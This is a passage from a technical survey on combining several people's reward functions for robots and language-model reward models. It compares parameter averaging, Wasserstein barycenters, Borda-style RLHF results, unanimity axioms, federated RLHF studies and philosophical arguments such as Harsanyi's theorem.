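Each scheme also depends on details unrelated to anyone's preferences. Rescaling to unit length makes influence depend on the units of the features. For example, if one owner has weights of (−1, −4) on steps and rug tiles and another has (−4, −1), their vectors are equally long. If the robot counts half-tiles instead, the vectors become (−1, −2) and (−4, −0.5), and after rescaling the first owner has 1.8 times as much influence as the second. Redundant features also affect a vector's length. One of the 23 Moral Machine features is the total number of characters, which is the sum of 20 others. A voter who cares only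 about the number of characters could have a single weight of 1 on the total or a weight of 1 on each of the 20 character types. The rewards are identical, but the second vector is 4.5 times as long, so rescaling it to unit length would divide its influence by 4.5.

Range scaling depends on which options are listed. If the designer adds a sixth place that group A rates at −9, A's range grows from 1 to 10 and its pull towards place 2 falls to a tenth, even if nobody would send the robot to the sixth place. Scaling by the standard deviation depends on how often each option comes up. In Feffer and colleagues' model, where options favour no direction, it gives the same result as scaling to unit length.

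Zilberstein and colleagues reduce the problem of units by first converting each objective of the transplant system to a scale from 0 to 1. They then scale each person's weights to form a vector of length one and average the vectors. They note that averaging requires a common normalisation, and that they could have made each person's weights sum to one instead. The choice affects how much each person influences the average. If someone cares equally about all six objectives, their unit-length weights sum to 2.45, compared with 1 for someone who cares about only one objective. Unit length therefore gives the first person 2.45 times as much influence, relative to the second, as they would have if each person's weights summed to one.

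Rescaling also gives weak evidence the same weight as strong evidence. In the two-route flat, every learned vector points either towards the hallway or directly away from it. A household that took the hallway on four trips out of ten gets a short vector pointing away from it. After rescaling to unit length, that vector exactly cancels the vector of a household that took the hallway on nine trips out of ten. If the first household had taken the hallway on two more of its ten trips, the two rescaled vectors would have been identical.

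We can't tell from behaviour which scheme is right, because behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of anyone's rewards. Harsanyi's theorem, an argument for adding up people's utilities, doesn't set the scales either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoid comparing scales by mixing trips simulated with each reward function. If the simulated robot optimises perfectly, doubling a reward function doesn't change its trips.

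### One unit of mass each

The Wasserstein barycenter treats every client's reward function as one unit of mass, which limits how much a client gains by reporting large rewards. Suppose A reports (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), B reports (0, 0, 0, 100, 0), and they have equal weights. Averaging gives (0, 0.5, 0, 50, 0), so A hardly matters. In the barycenter with σ = 0.1, reporting 100 instead of 1 only raises the share of B's mass at place 4 from 73% to 99.6%. The barycenter's peak stays at place 3, and the share of mass there rises from 60% to 73%.

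However, every client contributes a unit of mass to the barycenter, even if it has no preference. Suppose 40% of clients want place 2 and the other 60% are indifferent between all five places. Averaging sends the robot to place 2, because the indifferent clients add nothing. In the barycenter, the indifferent clients' mass is spread evenly along the row, which pulls the result towards the centre. With σ = 0.1 and only the five places available, place 3 gets 40% of the mass and place 2 gets 20%, so the robot goes to place 3, which no client prefers. A client with too little data to learn anything would have the same effect as an indifferent one.

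### One large penalty can change the whole result

A single client can also weaken the limit on intensity. All clients share one σ in Millard and Baheri's Theorem 1, so a client with a very negative reward determines how much the server adds to every other client's reward.

Suppose A has 60% of the weight and wants place 2, B has 30% and wants place 4, and C has 10% and is indifferent. With σ = 0.1, the barycenter on the five places peaks at place 3, which has at least 60% of the mass. If C then learns that place 5 is the top of a staircase and gives it a reward of −10, the server has to raise σ above 10. At σ = 10.1, the share of A's mass at place 2 falls from 73% to 22%, and B's function is just as flat. The exact barycenter on the grid is now identical to A's distribution, so the robot goes to place 2. B and C have lost all influence, and the result no longer reflects C's penalty.

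As in the earlier staircase example, a large σ leaves only short moves between neighbouring places. When a slice of mass could go to either of two neighbouring places, the grid barycenter puts it where the clients with more than half of the weight do. Sinkhorn smoothing softens this effect, and as σ grows, the smoothed result approaches a blurred weighted average, which has no limit on intensity.

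Under parameter averaging, C's penalty lowers the reward only at place 5. But a client that prefers place 2 to place 3 could exaggerate a penalty at an irrelevant place to make the barycenter favor place 2. The error bound in Theorem 1 also grows roughly in proportion to the square root of σ.

The server could stop C from flattening other clients' functions by giving each client its own shift. It would subtract each client's lowest reward from all of that client's entries, then divide by their total. Multiplying a client's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, would then make no difference. But Theorem 1 doesn't cover separate shifts, the division would fail for a completely indifferent client because the total would be zero, and an error in a client's lowest reward would affect all of its other entries.

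### Shaping that cancels and shaping that doesn't

Potential-based shaping changes a reward function without changing the best policy, so two clients with the same goal may send differently shaped versions of it. Averaging handles this well. If client i's function includes the shaping term γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), the average includes

Σ αᵢ[γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)] = γΦ̄(s′) − Φ̄(s), where Φ̄ = Σ αᵢΦᵢ.

This is also a shaping term, so it doesn't affect the best policy.

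The barycenter lacks this protection. Suppose a robot in a long corridor can step left, stay put or step right, and two equally weighted clients agree that no move matters in itself. Client A's reward function includes a potential that rises by one with each place to the right, and client B's includes one that falls by one. With a discount factor close to 1, A's function gives about +1 for a step right, 0 for staying and −1 for a step left, while B's gives the reverse. Averaging the two functions correctly gives zero for every move.

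Suppose the barycenter's ground metric places staying put halfway between stepping left and stepping right. Much of A's mass is on stepping right and much of B's is on stepping left, so the barycenter puts mass on staying put. With σ = 1.1 and ties split evenly, the fused reward is 0.9 for staying put and −0.45 for a step in either direction. Each step therefore earns the robot 1.35 points less than staying put, although neither client objected to moving.

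Averaging has this protection only if the shaping term depends on the state the robot actually reaches. In Millard and Baheri's set-up, rewards depend only on the state and action, so a client can only learn the expected shaping term under its own dynamics. If one client's floor is slippery and another's isn't, the average can contain a remainder that affects the best policy. Rescaling before averaging also weakens this protection. If shaping doubles the length of a client's vector, scaling it to unit length halves the client's influence.

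How often this matters is unknown. The penalty on length discourages clients from adding unnecessary shaping, and a few simple features may be unable to represent shaping at all. But clients with different dynamics can still learn different versions of the same reward function, and the 64 features in the continuous tasks allow more such differences than the two in the grid worlds.

### Counting people or counting data

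Federated averaging usually sets αᵢ to client i's share of the data. The alternative is to give every person the same weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a study of the human judgements used to train chatbots, calculates one of its statistics both ways. To count people equally, it gives each case from an annotator who contributes k cases a weight of 1/k. The two results differed by less than one point in every category. The choice of weights matters more when the people who supply the most data also want something different from everyone else, for example if only households with large flats record hundreds of trips.

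Statisticians have a standard compromise for estimating a population's average. Let V be the variance of people's true weights around that average, and let S/n be the sampling error in one person's estimate after n trips. The most precise weighted mean gives each person a weight proportional to

1 / (V + S/n).

If everyone has the same goal, V is zero and the weight is proportional to n, as in federated averaging. If people differ greatly, V dominates and everyone counts almost equally. When the sampling error after ten trips equals V, someone with thirty trips gets 1.5 times the weight of someone with ten, not three times. The formula gives the most precise estimate of the average person's weights, but that doesn't make it fair to count someone less because they have few recorded trips.

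### Weighting by expertise

The server could also give more weight to demonstrators who seem more skilled. The method of Beliaev and Pedarsani does this through its estimate of each demonstrator's rationality parameter, βᵢ. In each round, the algorithm adjusts the shared weights in the direction

Σ βᵢ (observed feature counts of i − predicted feature counts of i),

so a demonstrator with a βᵢ of 2 has twice the pull of one with a βᵢ of 1 for the same mismatch. The algorithm lowers βᵢ when its model of a demonstrator earns more than the demonstrator did, according to that person's estimated reward, and raises it in the opposite case.

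Estimating each demonstrator's expertise works well when skill varies and the goal is clear. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined games played by a trained program with games played by people, whose recordings had different colours and frame rates. Adding the human games raised their method's score by 18% on *Space Invaders* and 16% on *Qbert*. A similar method that didn't estimate expertise gained about 1% or less. In a simulated hopping task, however, adding two weaker demonstrators' data to the best demonstrator's made their method perform worse. When all the demonstrators were good, estimating expertise made almost no difference.

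These tasks have an official score, so the shared goal is not in doubt. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that their basic objective allows the algorithm to set the shared reward to zero and explain each demonstrator entirely by a personal deviation, as if the population had no common goal. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the deviations, so the amount of agreement the method finds depends on both the data and the strength of the penalty.

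If people's values differ, an estimate of expertise can count dissent as incompetence. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* allows reliabilities from −1 to 1, where a negative value describes a worker who tends to choose the worse item. A worker who sincerely prefers the opposite of what the majority prefers would give the same answers, and the model would reverse them and count them as support for the majority. That the majority is right is also an assumption, because changing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

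*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what people want household and other social robots to do, judges annotators by how consistently they answer. Annotators see some scenarios twice, with the same scene, question and candidate actions, and the researchers measure how well the two sets of choices match. Someone with unusual but stable preferences therefore scores well. But repeated answers can't fully separate carelessness from weak preferences. A person who picks the better of two actions 73% of the time will give the same answer twice only 61% of the time, whichever the cause.

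One person's expertise can also vary from answer to answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes β to give less weight to comparisons that cognitive bias has probably distorted. This works when one model learns from all the comparisons together, because a low β reduces an unreliable answer's influence on that model.

The same adjustment can have the opposite effect in a federated system, where each client learns its reward function alone. For the owner who takes the hallway nine times in ten, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 doubles the inferred gap in reward from 2.2 to 4.4. If the server then averages the raw vectors, labelling this owner as careless doubles the owner's influence. To bring that influence below its original level, the server would also have to cut αᵢ by more than half.

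## Whose preferences do the reward models of language models reflect?

Chatbot developers usually train one reward model on judgements from many annotators, who mark the better of two answers. They seldom learn a separate reward function for each person. The training itself combines the annotators' preferences, so no server has to fuse separate reward functions.

The standard method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

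P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. Training fits the scores r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a and b are the only answers and 70% of the choices favour a, the fitted scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The result is the same whether 70% of annotators always prefer a and the rest always prefer b, or every annotator chooses a over b 70% of the time.

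### Training as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied or the day of the week. They prove that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

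The reason is that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An answer with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins. (A small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists, doesn't change this ranking.)

Their proof that this can go against the majority uses three answers. The table shows how much each group of annotators values each one.

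| Share of annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Answer a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%, and b beats c by 90% to 10%. If we count each answer as tied with itself, the average share of annotators preferring it is 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c. The reward model therefore scores b highest, although 60% of annotators rank a first and a is worth the most on average. Solving the training equations for this case gives a model that predicts that 46% of annotators prefer a to b, when 60% do. Without c in the data, a would score highest, so the choice between a and b depends partly on which other answers the developers collect.

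Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward misreporting, which annotators can exploit. In the same example, suppose a third of a's supporters falsely say they prefer c to b. Then b beats c by only 70% to 30%, b's average share falls to 0.53, and a wins. To do this deliberately, annotators would have to know which answers are close rivals, which may be hard when they see only one pair at a time.

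### What comparisons leave out

In this model each person always picks the answer they prefer, so only their ranking of the answers affects the result. A person's favourite answer counts the same whether it is worth 10 or 4 to them. This limits how much anyone can gain from having strong preferences or claiming to have them.

People who choose more consistently still have more influence, though the difference is smaller than under parameter averaging. Someone who picks the better answer 95% of the time moves the recorded shares about twice as far from an even split as someone who does so 73% of the time. Under parameter averaging, the first person would have about three times as much influence as the second.

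Ignoring strength of preference can also hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps the majority only slightly but badly hurts the pupils who need the money.

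More comparisons would not solve this problem. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In a second population, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Exactly half of each population prefers b, so the data are identical, but b is better than a on average in the first population and worse in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. They also show that standard training recovers this ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every answer. The grant example violates this condition because opinions vary much more about one answer than about the other.

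Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. They tested this on comparisons made under two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model relabelled half of the data under the opposite criterion, so that the reward model couldn't guess the criterion from the question. They then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

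A standard reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the prompts, one trained only on harmlessness for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. When the researchers judged each answer by the lowest percentile of its estimated distribution, the best version preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of prompts. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. If the hidden context is the annotator's identity, this method gives most influence to whoever likes an answer least. That helps to reject harmful answers, but it would also let a few people block answers that nearly everyone else wants.

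### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets more wins. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this is no longer guaranteed when the reward model is linear in fixed features, even if every annotator's preferences are linear in the same features.

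For example, suppose the features are an answer's length in words and its warmth on a scale from 0 to 100. A 70% majority has weights of (1, 3) and a 30% minority has weights of (−3, 1), so both groups like warmth, but the majority prefers longer answers and the minority prefers shorter ones.

| Answer | Words | Warmth | Reward to majority | Reward to minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 300 | 100 | 600 | −800 |
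| X | 200 | 100 | 500 | −500 |
| Y | 100 | 0 | 100 | −300 |
| Z | 99 | 1 | 102 | −296 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y. If annotators compare every pair equally often and always choose the answer they prefer, standard training gives weights of about 0.0041 per word and 0.0024 per point of warmth. Z is one word shorter and one point warmer than Y, so the reward model scores Z 0.0017 below Y, contrary to everyone's preference.

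The same two weights have to fit all six comparisons. Y and Z are so similar that changing the weights hardly affects the predicted choice between them, but it does affect the predictions for the other five pairs, on which the groups disagree. Training therefore sets the weights almost entirely to fit those five pairs.

Parameter averaging would have ranked Z above Y, because when everyone agrees on how to rank a pair and each person's learned weights rank it correctly, the averaged weights give the same ranking. The Wasserstein barycenter does not guarantee this. In the earlier obstacle example, it gave the highest reward to the place that both groups had ranked lowest.

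Ge and colleagues show that the problem affects a broad class of training losses, including the standard one. These losses also violate a second condition, *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires that if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the trained model should produce that ranking. In the example above, some set of weights does produce the majority's ranking, but the trained model ranks Y and Z in the wrong order.

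Training on each pair's majority verdict, instead of on individual choices, satisfies the second condition but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can always satisfy unanimity, because a 51% majority and a 100% majority give the same verdict.

They propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. It scores each answer by how many others it beats in majority votes, then fills a ranking from the top. Each position goes to the highest-scoring answer that some set of weights could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. Applying the rule requires knowing the majority verdict on every pair of answers and which verdicts were unanimous, but developers usually collect only a few comparisons from each person.

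Most reward models are neural networks whose features change during training, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It applies most clearly when a developer fits a linear reward to features from a frozen language model.

### Can more flexible models or better data help?

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) examine whether a more flexible reward model avoids the problem. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Unanimity then requires only that an answer get a higher reward than another if it is better by every principle.

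They prove that standard training can still violate unanimity if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. The polynomial counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises, with four for a linear reward and eight for a quadratic one. This is consistent with the Borda result, because a model flexible enough to give every answer in the data its own score would respect unanimity.

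Changing the data works better for linear rewards. A comparison between two answers corresponds to the difference between their feature vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training respects unanimity, even for comparisons not in the data, if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two voters differ. In this setting, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's vector. If θ went against a direction that everyone prefers, tilting θ toward that direction would reduce its angle to every voter's vector and lower the loss, so θ couldn't have been the best fit.

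Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences, but covering all directions evenly is harder with real answers and hundreds of features. Covering them evenly isn't enough on its own, because Hollender and Kraiczy also show that unanimity can fail if the lengths vary with direction.

For the standard loss, we can also work out which weights this ideal data would produce. If the chosen answer scores higher by s, the loss is

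log(1 + e^(−s)) = log(2 cosh(s/2)) − s/2.

The first term on the right is the same whichever answer the voter chose. If the directions are evenly spread, its average depends only on the length of θ. The average of the second term depends on the direction of θ, and it reduces the loss most when θ points along the mean of the voters' vectors after each is scaled to length one.

So under these conditions, pooled training ranks answers exactly as parameter averaging with unit-length vectors would. It also shares the weakness that Feffer and colleagues found in averaging. If a 30% minority's vector is 150° from the majority's, the minority wins only 12.5% of the disputes. Yet even that is too much under pairwise majority consistency, which requires the majority to win every dispute. Hollender and Kraiczy confirm that this second condition can fail even with ideal data.

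### Correcting answers one by one

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and the data as they are. They add a separate correction εᵢ to each answer's linear reward, so that its score becomes θ·xᵢ + εᵢ. A linear programme then finds the smallest total correction that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order. If majority verdicts form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, the method drops enough of them to break the cycle but keeps all the unanimous ones. (They also note that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect weight vector, which can be corrected.)

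The corrections exist only for answers in the data, so a developer can't use them to score new answers. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises mistakes the linear part makes on its own, and they tested the linear part without the corrections. Their data came from an experiment on group deliberation, in which five people at a time ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, which gave 2,000 statements, and described each statement with 768 features.

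| Share of pairs reversed | Standard training | With corrections in training |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All pairs | 17.5% | 1.4% |

Standard training therefore reversed unanimous preferences on real data, though much less often than majority ones. The new method's advantage may be smaller in practice because the researchers counted mistakes on the same pairs they used for fitting. A model with 768 weights can fit many pairs without learning anything that carries over to new statements.

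A reward model that agrees with the majority on nearly every question also isn't necessarily fairer. When five people judge each question, its choice can match three of them and contradict the other two every time.

### Keeping groups separate

Another approach is to give each group its own reward model and combine the scores. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared four ways to do this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual process of training a chatbot against a reward model.

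They used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. Each country was one client, so a small country counted as much as a large one. A language model with two billion parameters had to predict either the share of people who would choose each option or the order of the options from most to least popular. It gave a single response for all countries. Each country's client scored the response against its own preferences, and the server combined these scores into one reward for training. The four rules were:

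- the average score
- the lowest score
- the highest score
- an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low scores in the past.

If every country scores one response higher than another, the first three rules also give that response the higher combined reward. The adaptive rule does the same as long as its weights stay fixed.

The adaptive rule keeps a running average hᵢ of each country's scores and computes weights αᵢ that sum to one and are proportional to exp((1 − hᵢ)/0.1). If one country's running average is 0.1 lower than another's, its weight is 2.7 times as large. The combined reward is the logarithm of the mean of exp(αᵢrᵢ), where rᵢ is country i's score for the response. With many countries, each αᵢ is small, so the formula behaves almost like a weighted average. When the scores are nearly equal, the server uses the plain average instead.

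The next table shows results on the ranking task for models trained with a position-weighted score. With four options, a response earns 0.4 for getting the first place right, 0.3 for the second, 0.2 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth, so random guessing averages 0.25.

| Rule | Mean over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest | 0.54 | 0.45 |
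| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest mean score across countries, but plain averaging had the highest score for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score and calls it the highest, but the results table lists 0.61 as the mean over countries. On the prediction task, the rules often scored almost the same. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

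### The 28% gain in APPA

The same researchers developed the adaptive rule further in *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), testing it on three language models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They reused the Pew questions and added OpinionQA, a set of American surveys in which the groups are demographic, such as Protestants, Republicans or people without a high-school diploma. They report that the rule improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging.

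That figure comes from one of the six combinations of model and data on the ranking task. The table shows the worst-served group's score in each combination, including its score with the original model before the study's training.

| Groups and model | Original model | Average | Lowest | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
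| Countries, Qwen | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The 28% gain is the increase from 0.359 to 0.461 in the first row. In that case, the model trained on average scores served its worst-off country less well than the original model had, and the adaptive rule improved on the original model by 6%. The adaptive rule's gains over averaging were 17% and 22% for the other two models on the country data, and between 2% and 10% on the American data. When the task was predicting shares, the worst-served group gained only 2% to 4% for the two larger models.

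The tables give one figure per setting without a margin of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. But the adaptive rule beat averaging in all six rows, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. In the 2025 evaluation, averaging was better for the worst-served country on the same kind of task. The two studies differ in several settings, including the score at which the server switches to plain averaging, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

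Maximising the lowest score wasn't always the best method for the worst-served group. The server finds the lowest score separately for each response, and a different group may give it each time, so a model can raise those minimums without raising any one group's average by much. Training on a single group's score at a time also discards information in the other groups' scores that the model could have learned from.

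Both studies score responses against predicted preferences. Many countries have survey answers for only some of the questions, so a small model, trained earlier on the groups' survey data, estimates how each group would have answered the rest. Both the training reward and the final test scores come from these estimates. If the estimates are wrong about a small group, the results could show responses matching that group's preferences when its members would disagree.

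Groups could also easily exploit the adaptive rule if they reported their own scores. A group that subtracted 0.1 from all its scores would appear badly served, and its weight relative to the others would grow 2.7-fold, even though its preferences hadn't changed. Subtracting a constant wouldn't help the group under plain averaging.

### A Wasserstein distance that only scores answers

Both studies use a Wasserstein distance to measure how far the language model's predicted shares are from a group's, but neither computes a barycenter of the groups' reward functions. Suppose the options are "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", a group's shares are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the model predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Matching the group means moving 0.1 from "agree" to "disagree", which is two places away, so the distance is 0.2. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues divide this by the largest possible distance, which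 is 2, and subtract the result from 1, so the group's score is 0.9. The server then uses one of the rules above to combine the groups' scores, which are single numbers.

The choice of distance can still affect whose views the model learns. With this score and plain averaging, the ideal prediction is the one with the smallest average distance to the groups' shares. Because the score uses the distance moved rather than its square, this prediction is a kind of median. If more than half of the groups had identical shares, the ideal prediction would match theirs exactly, whatever the other groups' shares were. With squared distances, as in the Wasserstein barycenter, the other groups would still pull the prediction towards their own views.

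Fusing reward models for free-text answers with a barycenter would be much harder. Developers would need a distance between any two answers and a fixed list of answers to spread the mass over. They would also have to decide which answers count as between two others, and people who disagree about the answers may also disagree about which ones are in between.

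## What would justify one rule over another?

Someone who combines reward functions may be estimating a goal that all the demonstrators share from their imperfect behaviour, or settling competing claims between demonstrators who want different things. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes the same two views of voting. On the first view, some candidates really are better than others, and each vote is noisy evidence of which ones are. On the second, voters have different preferences, and an election is a way to reach a compromise.

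If the server is estimating an answer that every household wants to get right, the rule should be judged by its accuracy. An outlying household has probably made a mistake, so the server can discount it, and people have little reason to misreport. If the households are in dispute over what they want, the outlying household may be the one that most needs protection. The rule should then be judged by whether each group gets a fair share, whether people have agreed to the rule or reasonably could, and whether anyone can gain by lying.

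A rule can work well for settling disputes but badly for estimation, or the reverse. Random dictatorship, for example, has advantages in a dispute, but it is a poor estimator because it ignores everyone except one person.

Ariel Procaccia has worked on both problems. His study of like-minded teachers assumes one underlying reward function. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) explicitly contrasts that assumption with its own, that people's reward functions differ because their values do.

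### Every estimator assumes a pattern of errors

A standard way to choose an estimator is to state how demonstrators err, then find the estimate that makes the data most probable. If each person's weights are the true weights plus independent bell-curve errors, equally large in every direction, that estimate is the mean weight vector. If the true reward has a single peak and each person misplaces it by a bell-curve error, the estimate is the mean position, which is also the barycenter of the peaks. The choice between averaging weights and taking the barycenter therefore depends on how demonstrators are assumed to err.

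Conitzer and Sandholm ask which voting rules always choose the answer that makes the votes most probable, given some pattern of independent errors. One test is to split the voters into two groups. If an answer makes each group's votes most probable, it also makes all the votes together most probable, so a rule of this kind that gives the same result for both groups must give that result for everyone. The Borda count passes this test, but the Bucklin rule can fail it. The Bucklin rule counts first choices, then adds second choices and so on until some candidate has the support of more than half the voters.

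Parameter averaging and the exact barycenter both pass this test, but passing is weak support for either. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that if one person's errors may depend on another's, any voting rule is the best estimator for some pattern of errors. Justifying a rule this way therefore requires defending the assumed pattern of errors, for example by measuring how demonstrators misplace a goal whose position is known.

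Adding more people helps only under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that jurors judge independently and are equally likely to be right. If each juror's chance of being right is better than even, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With 101 jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each juror is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

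### Do people share a moral grammar?

Households can be right or wrong about where a charging dock is, but it is less clear what they would be right or wrong about when the reward function expresses values. Noothigattu and colleagues defend the idea of a shared moral reward with an analogy to Noam Chomsky's linguistics that the philosopher John Rawls drew in 1971. Competent speakers know the rules of their grammar but still make mistakes when they forget, get distracted or lose interest, and we don't conclude from those mistakes that they have a different grammar. Rawls suggested that people likewise share moral rules but follow them imperfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues add that experiments in moral psychology support the theory.

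If they are right, much of the disagreement between demonstrators is noise, and a good estimator should remove it. They also give a more practical reason for the assumption. If people's reward functions differed widely, the combined policy might not be coherent, and without a true reward there would be nothing to measure its quality against. That makes the assumption useful for proving theorems, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

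The analogy also doesn't fit their model very well. A distracted speaker makes a mistake in one sentence and not in the next, whereas a teacher's weights in the model are wrong in the same way every time. Someone who consistently gives a consideration the same unusual weight, and defends it when asked, is more like the speaker of another dialect. Asking people again would identify some of the noise, because lapses of attention should vary from day to day, but it wouldn't separate a lasting bias from a sincere difference in values.

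A pluralist can also draw on linguistics. Even if all human languages share some principles, English puts the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after, and neither is a mistaken version of the other. People could similarly share many moral concerns but weigh them differently without anyone being wrong. On this view, a person's inconsistencies may be noise, but the differences that remain after everyone has corrected their own mistakes are competing claims that need to be settled. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a way to do this by combining people's views fairly instead of looking for principles they all accept.

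Moral anti-realists go further and deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think and feel, so the average would have no independent moral truth to approximate. Estimation might still have a place, because the facts that a group tries to track can be constructed or relative, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) write in *Social Epistemology*. One such fact could be what a person would want after careful thought. That person's choices today are noisy evidence of it, so averaging their own choices over time could make sense. But different people might still want different things after careful thought, so this doesn't justify treating differences between people as noise.

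Believing in moral facts doesn't by itself justify averaging either. If most people share a prejudice, the average will contain it, and recruiting more people won't remove it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund acknowledges doubts about whether political questions have correct answers and whether the public would be good at finding them. He thinks epistemic proceduralism can meet these doubts because it requires only modest accuracy from democratic procedures. Some such requirement seems necessary even in a dispute, because choosing among the five places at random would treat every household equally but ignore what any of them wants.

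### The case for a weighted sum

One argument for averaging doesn't need a shared true reward. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises:

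1. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, so a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes.
2. Each person's own ranking does too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value of any lottery is a weighted sum of its values to each person, with positive weights.

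To see why, suppose that of the five places, place 2 is worth 1 to group A and 0 to group B, place 4 is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, and place 3 is worth 0.5 to each. A coin toss between places 2 and 4 is also worth 0.5 to each group. Both groups are therefore indifferent between the toss and place 3, so by the third premise the toss and place 3 have the same overall value. By the first premise, the toss's overall value is the average of the values of places 2 and 4, so place 3 must be halfway between them. Repeating the argument with other odds rules out every formula except a weighted sum, plus possibly a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

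A robot that maximises expected return already satisfies the first premise. So a single fused reward function that respects every unanimous preference must rank policies as a weighted sum of the demonstrators' rewards would. Averaging with positive weights always does this, but the barycenter may not, as in the obstacle example.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a similar theorem for reinforcement learning. It also shows that, apart from a few degenerate cases, several other ways of combining goals can't be written as a single reward function. One of these gives the first goal absolute priority and uses the second only to break ties. A designer who wants such a rule would have to keep the reward functions separate rather than fuse them into an ordinary reward function.

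### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving group A a weight of 0.99 and group B 0.01 satisfies all three premises, and so does every scheme that rescales each person's reward function before averaging. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses a weaker third premise, which requires only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is, so the weights can be negative. Pitis gives the example of a choice that matters only to a sociopath, where society might prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

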